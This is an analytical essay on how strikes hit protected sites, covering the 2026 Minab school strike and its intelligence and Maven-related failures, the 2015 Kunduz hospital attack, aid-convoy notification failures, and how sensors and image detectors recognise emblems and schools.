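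Planners may also have been prompted directly to take that look. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for users to re-verify old intelligence.

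If these reports are accurate, there was reason to doubt the incorrect Minab record before the strike. The alerts did not identify the building as a school, but they showed that its recorded description might be out of date. More than two dozen senators objected in a letter to the Pentagon that the administration had spent weeks planning the war and so had time to act on the alerts (U.S. Senate, 2026).

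A possible defence of the commanders, which no source makes, is that most entries on the list may have carried the same alert. It would then have done little to show which targets were dangerous, and users may have learned to dismiss it. No public account gives the share of targets with an alert, which matters for deciding what to fix. A rare alert that commanders overrode would point to a failure of command, while alerts on almost every target would also point to a neglected database.

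### An illustrative model of ageing records

A simple model shows why age alone is a reason to recheck a target. Suppose that sites change use at a constant rate λ per year, and that an entry was correct when someone last checked it. The probability that the entry is wrong after t years without another check is:

P(wrong) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 1% and t = 7, this is 6.8 per cent, or about 68 of 1,000 targets. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption chosen only to illustrate the calculation, and nobody has published a measured rate for Iranian military sites. At the same rate, about 18 per cent of 20-year-old entries, like some of those in Syria, would be wrong.

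Only some of these errors would involve protected sites. A barracks might have become a warehouse, an empty lot or a different kind of barracks. If one changed site in 20 had become a school, a clinic or another protected site, there would be three or four such sites among the 68 wrong entries. A review that caught nine in ten of them would reduce the expected number of protected sites still wrongly listed to about 0.3.

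Real sites change at different rates. A missile silo rarely becomes anything else, but surplus buildings at the edge of a base in a growing city could easily become a school. A more careful model would give each type of facility its own λ, and staff could then recheck the entries with the highest λt first.

The model also depends on what counts as a check. The clock t should restart only when someone compares the entry with current evidence, not when someone rereads the record and confirms that it describes a military target. If the fence at Minab marks the change of use, the record had been wrong since 2016 at the latest, so the later revalidations cannot have been checks in this sense.

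Rechecking the targets seems like modest work by comparison. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare an old and a current image of each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about one 40-hour week for 13 people. That figure is also illustrative, and hard cases would take longer. The work could still have fitted into weeks of planning, although the Pentagon may have lacked the people to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that the posts were already hard to fill by 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

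### The role of AI

Most of the first explanations attributed the error to people rather than AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and was probably a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists. They said that the base was a fixed site, which planners would have selected long in advance, and that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

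Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but nobody is known to have run such a check. Software can compare satellite images and flag changes, and Albergotti's experts said that reviewers would normally request this if they noticed an anomaly, but reviewers who trusted the record would not have noticed one.

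Later accounts give the software a larger role. On 18 September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. It is the original source of the widely repeated accounts of a cascade of preventable failures. In Torpey's summary, the officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is not clear why.

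Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said that these had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically feasible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since nobody may have ordered that function.

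The two sets of accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. DIA's record was wrong before Project Maven existed, so Maven did not create the error. The dispute is over whether the software made people less likely to catch it. Just Security suggests that Maven could have done so if it "laundered" the old classification into the strike package by making it look like a confident analytical finding. A planner may question the age of a ten-year-old database entry, but might be less inclined to question a recommendation that appears to draw on dozens of sources. The September officials have the advantage of having worked on the review, but their institution would look better if a contractor's product shared the blame.

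Other critics are more concerned with pace. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left less time for further confirmation, and that Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each package, and that a design flaw can do outsized damage when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, said such harm had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

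Speed cannot explain why analysts failed to update the record in the years before the war, when they had ample time. The Belgrade error also occurred without any such software. The stronger argument may be that speed increases the number of targets. A force that plans to strike 1,000 sites in a day has to go further down its list than one that plans to strike 100, and the lower entries are likely to include more places that no one has examined for years. Faster software makes the larger plan possible. Unless reviewers or automated checks increase at the same rate, more outdated entries will reach approval, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own.

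The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that ran within Maven, is also uncertain. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account connects Claude specifically to the school.

### The state of the investigation

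Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which assess whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. Cohen reports that the military never ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, and that this review had still not begun in early July. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this prominence. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

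That investigation reached Central Command in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but in July the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay to the complexity of failures that went back years. Other sources said Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews which other records might have the same fault.

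President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, and said in June that he did not think it was American. In July he said that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime (AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). Torpey quotes its conclusion that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission found that the United States had acted recklessly because it was aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and it classified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack.

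Just Security had earlier judged a war-crimes prosecution unlikely to succeed on the facts then known. It was considering a different offence, intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and assumed that nobody in the chain knew about the school. It still thought that the failure to verify was itself a violation of the law of war, and that a court-martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic. The later reports of bypassed warnings strengthen the case for recklessness but do less to show intent, because a commander can know that a record is old without knowing that the building is a school.

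The midterm elections of 3 November brought no disclosure. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

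## When the warning does not reach the people firing: Kunduz and notified aid convoys

The school in Minab apparently had no entry on the no-strike list, or none that planners saw. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), an international medical charity, ran a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz that was on the list with the correct coordinates. But the crew of a US gunship did not have the list, and on 3 October 2015 they fired on the hospital for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

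US Central Command (CENTCOM) released its investigation in April 2016. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, a team under three generals from outside Afghanistan interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence. MSF (2015) had published its own review a month after the strike, based on staff interviews, phone records and satellite images. The review covers events inside the hospital, since MSF could not see what happened on the military side. General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, explained several technical details at a press briefing in November 2015.

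### Correct coordinates, correctly filed

MSF had run the trauma centre in Kunduz since 2011. The warring parties, including the US military, had endorsed a ban on weapons inside the hospital. When heavy fighting broke out in the city between the government and the Taliban on 28 September 2015, wounded people filled the corridors, and the hospital expanded from 92 beds to as many as 140.

The next day, MSF e-mailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Department of Defense, the US Army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries, as it had done before. It gave one point for the main building and one for the office, about 40 metres apart. Both American recipients replied that they had passed the coordinates on to the appropriate parties. A UN intermediary also confirmed sending them to Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan. CENTCOM later confirmed that the location was properly entered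 on the no-strike list.

The first barrier therefore held, but the replies to MSF covered only the first handover or two. MSF could not tell from them whether the crew of any particular aircraft would have access to the list.

### From take-off to the wrong building

US special forces in Kunduz were supporting Afghan troops who wanted to retake the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service from the Taliban. The aircraft sent to help was an AC-130U, a transport plane fitted with guns, which circles its target while firing. According to Campbell, it took off 69 minutes earlier than planned because of a report that troops were in contact with the enemy. The crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike data that would have shown the hospital.

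A pre-flight briefing should give the crew the no-strike list. At Kunduz, an emergency call took priority over the briefing, and there is a case for allowing that, since soldiers under fire may not survive an hour's delay. But the crew could have had access to the list without the briefing. The hospital had been in the same place for four years, so even a months-old copy stored permanently on the aircraft would probably have shown it.

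Headquarters might still have sent the data during the flight, but the aircraft's electronics failed, and the crew could no longer transmit video or exchange e-mails and other electronic messages. Without the video, staff on the ground could not see what the crew saw, which removed another safeguard. Voice radio still worked, and a crew that knew it had left without the list could have asked someone to read out the protected sites near the target.

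On arrival, the crew believed someone had targeted them with a missile and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the city. At that distance the targeting system was less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from it.

The coordinates partly worked as a barrier, because the crew realised that an empty field could not be the target. But they then searched the area for a likely building, even though the empty field was also a sign that the system was pointing in the wrong place.

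They found a large building that roughly matched the description radioed by the ground force, but it was the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target. The description was too general to distinguish the two buildings. The ground force commander could not correct the mistake without a view of either building and relied on reports from the Afghan partners.

The crew had one more chance to notice the error when the aircraft returned to its original orbit and the system aligned with the correct building, leaving them with two candidates. According to CENTCOM, after an exchange involving the ground force commander and the controller directing the aircraft, the crew turned the weapons back to the building they had seen first. Campbell said the crew had become fixated on the description. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

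Two conflicting locations and no sign of fighters seem to create enough doubt to call for presuming a building civilian. The United States did not yet accept that presumption, but it still had a duty to verify the target.

### The last check before firing

About a minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram airfield and gave the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. These were the hospital's coordinates. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

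This was the best chance that night to stop the strike, because staff had both the correct no-strike list and the true aim point for the first time. It failed because they had no video from the aircraft and believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. They also had only about a minute to recognise one set of coordinates among many, apparently without a tool to do it for them.

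The comparison would have worked only with the coordinates that the crew sent, because the gunship was aiming at the hospital and the distance *d* was zero. The intelligence headquarters was about 400 metres from the hospital, so a check using its coordinates might well have passed the strike. A check at the moment of approval tests where the force intends to fire, so it can miss an error like the one in Kunduz, where the guns were pointing at a different place.

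The collateral damage estimate was not a dependable safeguard either, because the 2015 instruction's exemption for aircraft guns covers even the largest gun on an AC-130U, which is 105 mm.

### The calls to stop

The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. The hospital had 105 patients, and surgeons were using a quiet night to catch up on operations. At 2:19, an MSF representative in Kabul called Resolute Support to report that the hospital had been hit. MSF then called the Red Cross at 2:20 and the UN's humanitarian office at 2:32. According to CENTCOM, the strike ended at about 2:38.

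By that timeline, 19 of the 30 minutes of firing came after the first call. The duty to cancel an attack should have been the final safeguard, and MSF had supplied the information needed to act on it. But the people who took the calls did not know which aircraft was firing or whose it was. They relayed messages through several levels of command until the special forces commander on the ground understood that the gunship was hitting the hospital. CENTCOM judged that several personnel took inadequate steps during this period.

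Accounts differ on how the firing ended. Campbell said in November 2015 that the gunship had already stopped when commanders realised their mistake. If so, the calls did not end the strike. According to CENTCOM's later summary, the ground commander halted it. Staff interviewed by MSF remembered the strike lasting an hour or more, until sometime between 3:00 and 3:15. MSF has asked the United States to explain the difference.

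### Which links software now automates

CENTCOM attributed the Kunduz hospital strike to human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment. It also mentioned fatigue, as the special forces had been fighting for days. The strike was not an AI failure, since no decision-support system proposed the hospital as a target or ranked it.

Software now handles several of the steps that failed. Systems such as Maven carry a target from selection to the strike order without anyone having to read out a grid reference. If the aim point reaches such a system in digital form, the system can compare it with every no-strike entry in the area in a fraction of a second. That would have prevented the failure at Bagram if someone had built the check and it had run on the aim point just before firing.

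Other weaknesses would remain. The gunship lost its data connection, so an automatic check at headquarters would have worked only if someone typed in the coordinates that the crew gave by voice. Image models now help match buildings to descriptions, and a model looking for a large building in a walled compound could also select the hospital. A connected system might also spread the mistake faster. In 2015 the wrong identification stayed mostly with one crew, but a shared map could show the hospital to everyone as the confirmed Taliban position.

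### Discipline and the dispute over intent

The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Commanders removed some from their posts, sent five out of Afghanistan, and ordered reprimands, counselling and retraining. Three members of the aircrew went before boards that reviewed their flight certification. Eckel (2016), in *USA*, reported that none of the 16 faced a court-martial. CENTCOM pointed out that a reprimand can limit an officer's advancement.

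Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement but had not committed a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", and none of those involved knew that the building was a hospital. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) said this view conflicted with some interpretations of international law.

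The disagreement is largely about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, is enough for a war crime. A legal note, *U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation Finding That October 2015* (2017), collects material on both sides. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, and the UN mission in Afghanistan wrote that an attack on a hospital may be a war crime if it is deliberate. However, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike in 2026 also relied on recklessness.

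Recklessness in Kunduz is arguable on the published facts, but far from certain. The crew knew their coordinates did not match the building they had chosen. It is less clear that they saw the mismatch as a risk of hitting civilians, since they seem to have been convinced they had resolved it.

MSF did not accept that the US military should investigate itself. Four days after the strike, it called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I. The commission said it was available but needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, which neither had given by November 2015. The Pentagon relied on its own investigation. In a statement published with MSF's review, general director Christopher Stokes said that from inside the hospital the attack looked as if it was "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy",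 but acknowledged that MSF did not have the view from the cockpit.

Some of that suspicion came from what Afghan officials said. The Afghan defence ministry claimed that terrorists had entered the hospital and used the buildings and the people inside as a shield, which MSF denied. The patients included about 20 wounded Taliban fighters and three or four wounded government fighters, but staff reported no armed fighters on the grounds and no shooting from there. Wounded fighters in a hospital are patients under the law, and a hospital does not lose its protection by treating them.

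The American findings support MSF on the main point. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, told reporters that US forces had received no fire from the hospital and that investigators had not found insurgents using it as a base. It is still unclear whether the rumours influenced anyone. On 1 October, a US official in Washington had asked MSF whether many Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital. The journalist Matthieu Aikins later suggested that Afghan forces might have misled the Americans on purpose. His reason was that the description they gave did not fit the distinctive layout of the intelligence headquarters. The US investigators did not suggest this.

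CENTCOM and MSF also differ on how visible the hospital was. CENTCOM found no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. MSF had put two of its own flags on the roof the day before, and the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light. Both accounts can be true, since an MSF flag is not a protective emblem and may not be recognisable through a night sensor.

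### How notification works

What MSF did on 29 September is the simplest form of notification, a message about a fixed site. Aid groups also notify movements, which means sending a route, a time window and a description of the vehicles. In either case, the information typically passes through a chain like this:

1. The aid group sends the details to an intermediary, often the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), or directly to a military liaison office.
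2. The intermediary puts them into a standard format and forwards them to the forces that take part.
3. A liaison office in each force acknowledges receipt and enters the details in a list or on a map.
4. Headquarters passes them to the units operating in the area.
5. The planner, pilot or drone operator sees them when choosing a target.

The aid group usually gets an acknowledgement from the second or third step, but the fifth step is the one that saves lives. As an illustration, if each step independently succeeded 95 per cent of the time, all five would succeed only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). For the whole chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time. Real failures are not independent, because a chaotic night can disrupt several steps at once, but the chain can still be unreliable even if no single office performs badly.

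Moving vehicles are harder to protect through notification than buildings. A hospital's notification can still help if it arrives a week late, but a convoy's is useless if it arrives a few hours late. Ambulances answering an emergency call may have no time to notify anyone.

### Syria: a list that attackers may have ignored

Notification also depends on the force receiving the coordinates wanting to avoid the site, which was doubtful in Syria. From 2014, OCHA ran a voluntary system that collected the locations of hospitals, schools and aid sites and passed them to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. Some medical workers feared that they were giving their locations to the air forces that were bombing them.

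In December 2019, The New York Times compiled a list of 182 notified sites using data from five relief groups, and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, about 15 per cent, since that April. This does not show whether notification made a site more or less likely to be hit, because there is no matching figure for similar sites whose locations were kept private.

The newspaper also found that relief groups had submitted some incorrect locations, and that the UN had only recently created a unit to verify them. Russian officials had been arguing that the list could not be trusted. A few wrong entries gave them a reason to doubt the rest, even though they could have checked most of the sites from the air.

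UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a board of inquiry in 2019 to examine a small number of attacks on notified sites and UN-supported sites in north-west Syria. The Syrian government did not let the board into the country. In its public summary of April 2020, the board concluded that it was "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible in most of the cases. The summary did not name Russia, and the board had no mandate to make legal findings. Human rights groups criticised the summary for its caution.

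Russia withdrew from the arrangement in June 2020. Its departure showed that OCHA could send coordinates but could not make anyone use them. Notification may still have had some value as evidence, because a force that has acknowledged a hospital's coordinates cannot easily claim later that it did not know about the hospital. Such evidence is more useful for prosecuting attacks than for protecting patients, and it is useful only if someone keeps the records and a court has jurisdiction.

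### World Central Kitchen: a coordinated route and an unseen logo

The Israeli military had a working channel for notifications of aid movements in Gaza when it killed seven people from World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American charity that provides meals in emergencies. On the night of 1 April 2024, the charity's staff escorted lorries of food to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah. They then drove away in three cars, which an Israeli drone struck one after another within a few minutes.

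WCK had coordinated the movement with the Israeli military in advance. The military's inquiry, published four days later, found that the details had not reached the people directing the drone. They had seen what they took to be a gunman on one of the lorries. They then thought they saw another person with a rifle get into one of the cars as the cars left the warehouse, though the object was probably a bag. They concluded that Hamas fighters were in the cars.

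The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs. Yoav Har-Even, the retired general who led the inquiry, told reporters that the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark. As in Kunduz, people on the ground had reason to think they were marked, but the people firing did not see the markings. A charity's logo is not a protective emblem, but seeing it would have given the operators a reason to stop and ask.

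This failure differs from the one in Kunduz, where the gunship's crew did not know there was a hospital below them. The Israeli officers knew they were watching an aid operation but decided that these cars were no longer part of it. A notification that identified each car and covered its movements after the delivery might have settled that question, but one that listed only a convoy and a route could not have.

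The operators also could have cancelled the attack between missiles. Survivors of the first strike moved to another car, which the drone then hit. The Israeli military's inquiry found that the attack had violated its standard procedures. Israel dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. WCK, like MSF before it, demanded an independent investigation.

Australia, one of whose citizens was killed, appointed the retired air chief marshal Mark Binskin to review the case. Binskin reported in August 2024 that Israeli forces had not knowingly attacked WCK, and blamed breaches of procedure, mistaken identification and errors in decision-making, probably made worse by confirmation bias. He also noted that locally hired armed guards had travelled with the lorries. If so, the officers may have seen a real weapon but misjudged what it meant. A notification that mentioned the guards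 could have explained the weapon.

### Notification since 2024

In 2024, Israel set up a joint coordination board at its Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, to bring aid organisations closer to the officers running operations. The board addresses the gap between the liaison office and headquarters, but the details of the World Central Kitchen convoy had been lost further down the chain, before they reached the people directing the drone.

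On 19 March 2025, Israeli tank fire hit a UN guesthouse in Deir al-Balah and killed a Bulgarian staff member. The UN said the warring parties knew the location well. In April, the Israeli military acknowledged firing the shell and said its forces had suspected an enemy presence and not identified the building as a UN facility. That explanation closely resembles the one given for Kunduz ten years earlier. The guesthouse was an easier case for notification than the WCK convoy because it did not move.

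Sudan offers no better evidence of progress. On the night of 2 June 2025, an attack near Al Koma in North Darfur hit a convoy of 15 UN lorries carrying food and nutrition supplies towards the besieged city of El Fasher, killing five people. The World Food Programme and UNICEF, which ran the convoy, said they had shared the route in advance and that the parties knew where the lorries were. The army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces each blamed the other. Because the attacker is unknown, it is impossible to tell whether the notification never reached the people firing, as in Gaza, or whether they received it and fired anyway.

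These cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Aid groups notify armed forces of a great many movements, most of the successful ones never make the news, and the forces involved do not publish how often a notification has stopped an attack. That last number would be the most useful for judging whether the systems have improved. A force could collect it by logging each time a notified site or convoy appeared near a proposed aim point, and whether the person about to fire had seen the notification.

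## Recognising emblems and protected buildings with sensors

The gunship crew at Kunduz could not easily have seen an emblem on the hospital, and the drone operators in Gaza could not see the charity's logo on its cars. Both attacks took place at night, and the people firing relied on sensors. Whether a marking shows up in a sensor's image depends on its size, the distance, the weather and the kind of radiation the sensor measures. If it does show up, a person or a program still has to recognise it.

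### How large an emblem has to be

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that each pixel covers. Dividing an emblem's width by the resolution gives the number of pixels across it. At 0.3 m per pixel, which is typical of the sharper commercial satellites, a 5 m emblem is about 17 pixels across. At 3 m per pixel, the same emblem is less than 2 pixels across, and its red and white blend into a pinkish dot.

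| Width of emblem | Pixels across at 0.3 m | At 0.6 m | At 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 5 m | 17 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 3 m (the Kabul warehouses in 2001) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 m (a typical ambulance marking) | 3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

These figures are generous, because a viewer has to make out the arms to tell a cross from a red patch. On the 3 m flags that the Red Cross used in its trials, the arms were 60 cm wide, or two pixels at 0.3 m per pixel. A flag lying flat also looks only about a third as deep as it is when seen from an aircraft 20 degrees above the horizon (sin 20° ≈ 0.34).

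The Red Cross has tested its emblem from the air since the 1930s. *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) reports trials with the Swiss armed forces in 1989 and 1990. In one, observers flew further and further from a set of emblems, viewing them at an angle of about 20 degrees, until they could no longer see them with the naked eye. They could not recognise a 5 m flag at 3 km or see a 10 m flag at 5 km. The 1 m cross on an ambulance was invisible even at 1 km, the shortest distance they tried. The weather was ideal, which Cauderay says happens on only about one day in five. The trials also showed that a red crescent is much harder to recognise than a red cross of the same size.

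A drone with a zoom lens can make out an emblem from farther away than the naked eye can, so these distances are not limits for a modern camera. But weapons have long been able to strike from beyond the range at which anyone can see an emblem. *The identification of medical aircraft in periods of armed conflict* (Eberlin, 1982) states that the emblem on a medical aircraft was often visible only from much less than 1,000 m, while homing missiles had a longer range. By the 1970s, the ICRC had already concluded that a visual emblem alone could no longer provide effective protection.

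### Why paint can vanish at night

Forces use two main kinds of night sensor. Image intensifiers amplify the faint light that objects reflect, including near-infrared light just beyond the visible range. Thermal cameras detect the heat that objects give off. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explains that thermal cameras register differences in temperature, not colour. A red cross and the white paint around it on a roof are normally at the same temperature, so the cross does not appear in a thermal image.

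In the 1989 trials, observers using a thermal camera 50 m away could see the test boards but none of the crosses on them. Warming the boards with car headlights produced only a bright spot. With image intensifiers, most of the boards were recognisable at 200 m, but the material made a large difference. A painted cross on one ambulance was clear at 50 m, while a fluorescent sticker on another was invisible.

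The black primer that Annex I recommends under the red paint therefore helps with only some infrared devices. One of the test boards had red paint over black, and the thermal camera could not show that cross either. A hospital that follows the treaty's advice on paint may still appear unmarked on a drone's thermal camera.

Tape that reflects thermal radiation well can help make emblems visible to thermal cameras. When the tape faces the sky, it reflects the cold sky and looks cooler than the cloth around it. In November 1995 the Red Cross put four flags with crosses made of this tape, from 2 m to 10 m wide, on the roof of a building. A Swiss army aircraft filmed them with a thermal camera, and the crosses were visible by day and by night, although dew made them fainter. In a trial at sea earlier that year, rain and thick cloud made small taped crosses on a lifeboat hard to identify. Loye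 considered the tape essential wherever armed forces use thermal cameras.

Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but it responds to shape and material, which paint does not change. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequences for self-guided weapons such as the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets by itself. The shell attacks an object if at least two of three properties match: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance on the same chassis as a troop carrier could match on all three. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a field hospital could instead arrange its tents or containers in the shape of a large cross, which a missile that navigates by measuring the terrain below it might recognise.

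### How an image detector works

When an emblem or a school does show up in an image, software can look for it. Image detectors mostly work in the same way, and a school detector by Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026), in *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, is a well-documented example:

1. *Training images.* The researchers collected aerial images of 12,000 school locations in the United States, at 0.6 m per pixel, and of 2,985 other places, such as hospitals and supermarkets. They discarded images that showed mostly forest, desert or sea around the recorded point.
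2. *Labels.* A separate program outlined the school buildings in the remaining 8,703 school images and drew a box around them. The researchers also drew accurate boxes by hand on a much smaller set.
3. *Training.* The detector learned roughly what schools look like from the automatic boxes, then improved on the hand-drawn ones. The team was most interested in how well this works with only 50 to 100 hand-labelled images.
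4. *Score.* Given a new image, the detector proposes boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the contents resemble a school.
5. *Threshold and output.* The program reports the boxes that score above a threshold and drops the rest.

The last step hides scores below the threshold from the user. If the threshold is 0.5, a building that scores 0.49 looks the same as an empty field.

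The Australian Army Research Centre also notes that detection software labels an object only if the object is in its library, so a system with only the categories "building" and "vehicle" will label a clinic a building. According to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, protective emblems appear to be missing from the training data of military models, or to be treated as background. If that is right, a red cross could be sharp in the image and still have no effect on the system's output. The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers.

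### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a force runs 1,000 proposed targets through a school detector, and 20 of them are really schools. The results might look like this at three thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Schools flagged | Missed protected sites | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 196 |

Lowering the threshold never adds missed sites or removes false holds. As the threshold falls, each additional site detected usually brings more false holds. Here, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 detects five more schools and adds 39 false holds, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 detects another two and adds 147.

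The right setting depends on how much worse a missed site is than a false hold. Let p be the probability that a building is protected, M the cost of a missed protected site and H the cost of a false hold. Holding fire has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, or:

p > H / (H + M)

If a missed site is 99 times as bad as a false hold, the force should hold whenever p is above 1 per cent. The law sets no such ratio, although the presumption of civilian status favours holding. A low threshold is easier to justify when a hold only means that an analyst spends a few minutes rechecking a fixed building than when it lets a mobile missile launcher escape.

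A detector's score can't be read as p, because it partly reflects the mix of images in training. Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024), in *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, trained UNICEF's models on one school image for every two others. Among the 1,000 targets above, the ratio is one to 49, so even if a score of 0.5 were exactly right for the training mix, it would mean a probability of only about 4 per cent here. An officer who read the score as a 50 per cent chance of a school would badly overestimate the probability, but under the 99-to-1 rule the building should still be held. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore be far too high for that rule.

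### What published tests have measured

No detection rate for protective emblems appears to be public, for either military or civilian imagery, and no armed force seems to have published one for ambulances, hospitals or schools. The closest evidence is a demonstration in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), in which a standard detector marked the red crosses on tents and trucks in video of a mobile military hospital. The demonstration shows that a detector can find the emblem in clear images, but it does not measure how often the detector would miss a cross in dust, at an angle or from several kilometres away. The paper suggests that the technology could have saved medical workers in Yemen. It also notes that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. A detector working from the same infrared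 image would have the same problem.

Schools are better covered, because UNICEF and its partners want to find them and connect them to the internet. Tingzon and colleagues tested whether models could identify satellite images that contained a school. Each image covered a 300 m square at 0.6 m per pixel. Their best models scored above 0.96 out of 1 across ten African countries. The score combines recall, the share of schools that the model finds, with precision, the share of flagged images that do contain one, over all thresholds. The result is impressive, but it does not give the miss rate at any one threshold, which a targeting staff would need.

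The test images were also easier than those a force would meet in war. Tingzon and colleagues removed pictures in which the school was missing or looked no different from the buildings around it. Elmimouni and colleagues kept only clear cases in their hand-labelled set. Both teams might have excluded an image of the Minab school, which was in a former naval building beside a base.

Models also lose accuracy far from the places they were trained on. In the UNICEF tests, a model trained in one country generally did well in neighbouring ones, but only a model trained on all ten countries did well everywhere. Retraining can help. *Signal from Space* (Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results in Lesotho from existing detectors adapted with few local labels. An armed force could do the same before a campaign if it had planned to and had reliable local examples.

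### Recognising what a building is used for

An emblem is a simple sign whose design hardly varies from country to country. Recognising a school takes more judgement, because no single feature defines one. Tingzon and colleagues list playgrounds, running tracks, basketball courts, open fields and groups of buildings as typical features. A hospital might have an ambulance bay, a helipad or a queue of vehicles at one entrance. Unlike an emblem, which is an explicit claim to protection, these features suggest what people do in a building.

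A big advantage of detection by use is that it requires no action by the site. It could also find schools that no register contains. Only about 7,000 of Kenya's estimated 33,000 schools have recorded coordinates, and Tingzon and colleagues found many recorded school locations that were several hundred metres off. A no-strike list built from such records would have the same gaps, but a detector could suggest entries for people to check. At Minab, the sports field on the asphalt was the kind of feature these models learn, though nobody has published a test of whether such a model would have found the school.

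Some of the detectors' mistakes would also matter less in targeting than in mapping. The UNICEF models did slightly worse in some cities, probably because hospitals, mosques and government buildings can look like schools from above. If a detector mistook a hospital for a school, the system would still be right to hold fire, because both are protected sites. A government building might be a lawful target, though, and in that case mistaking it for a school would make the system hold fire unnecessarily.

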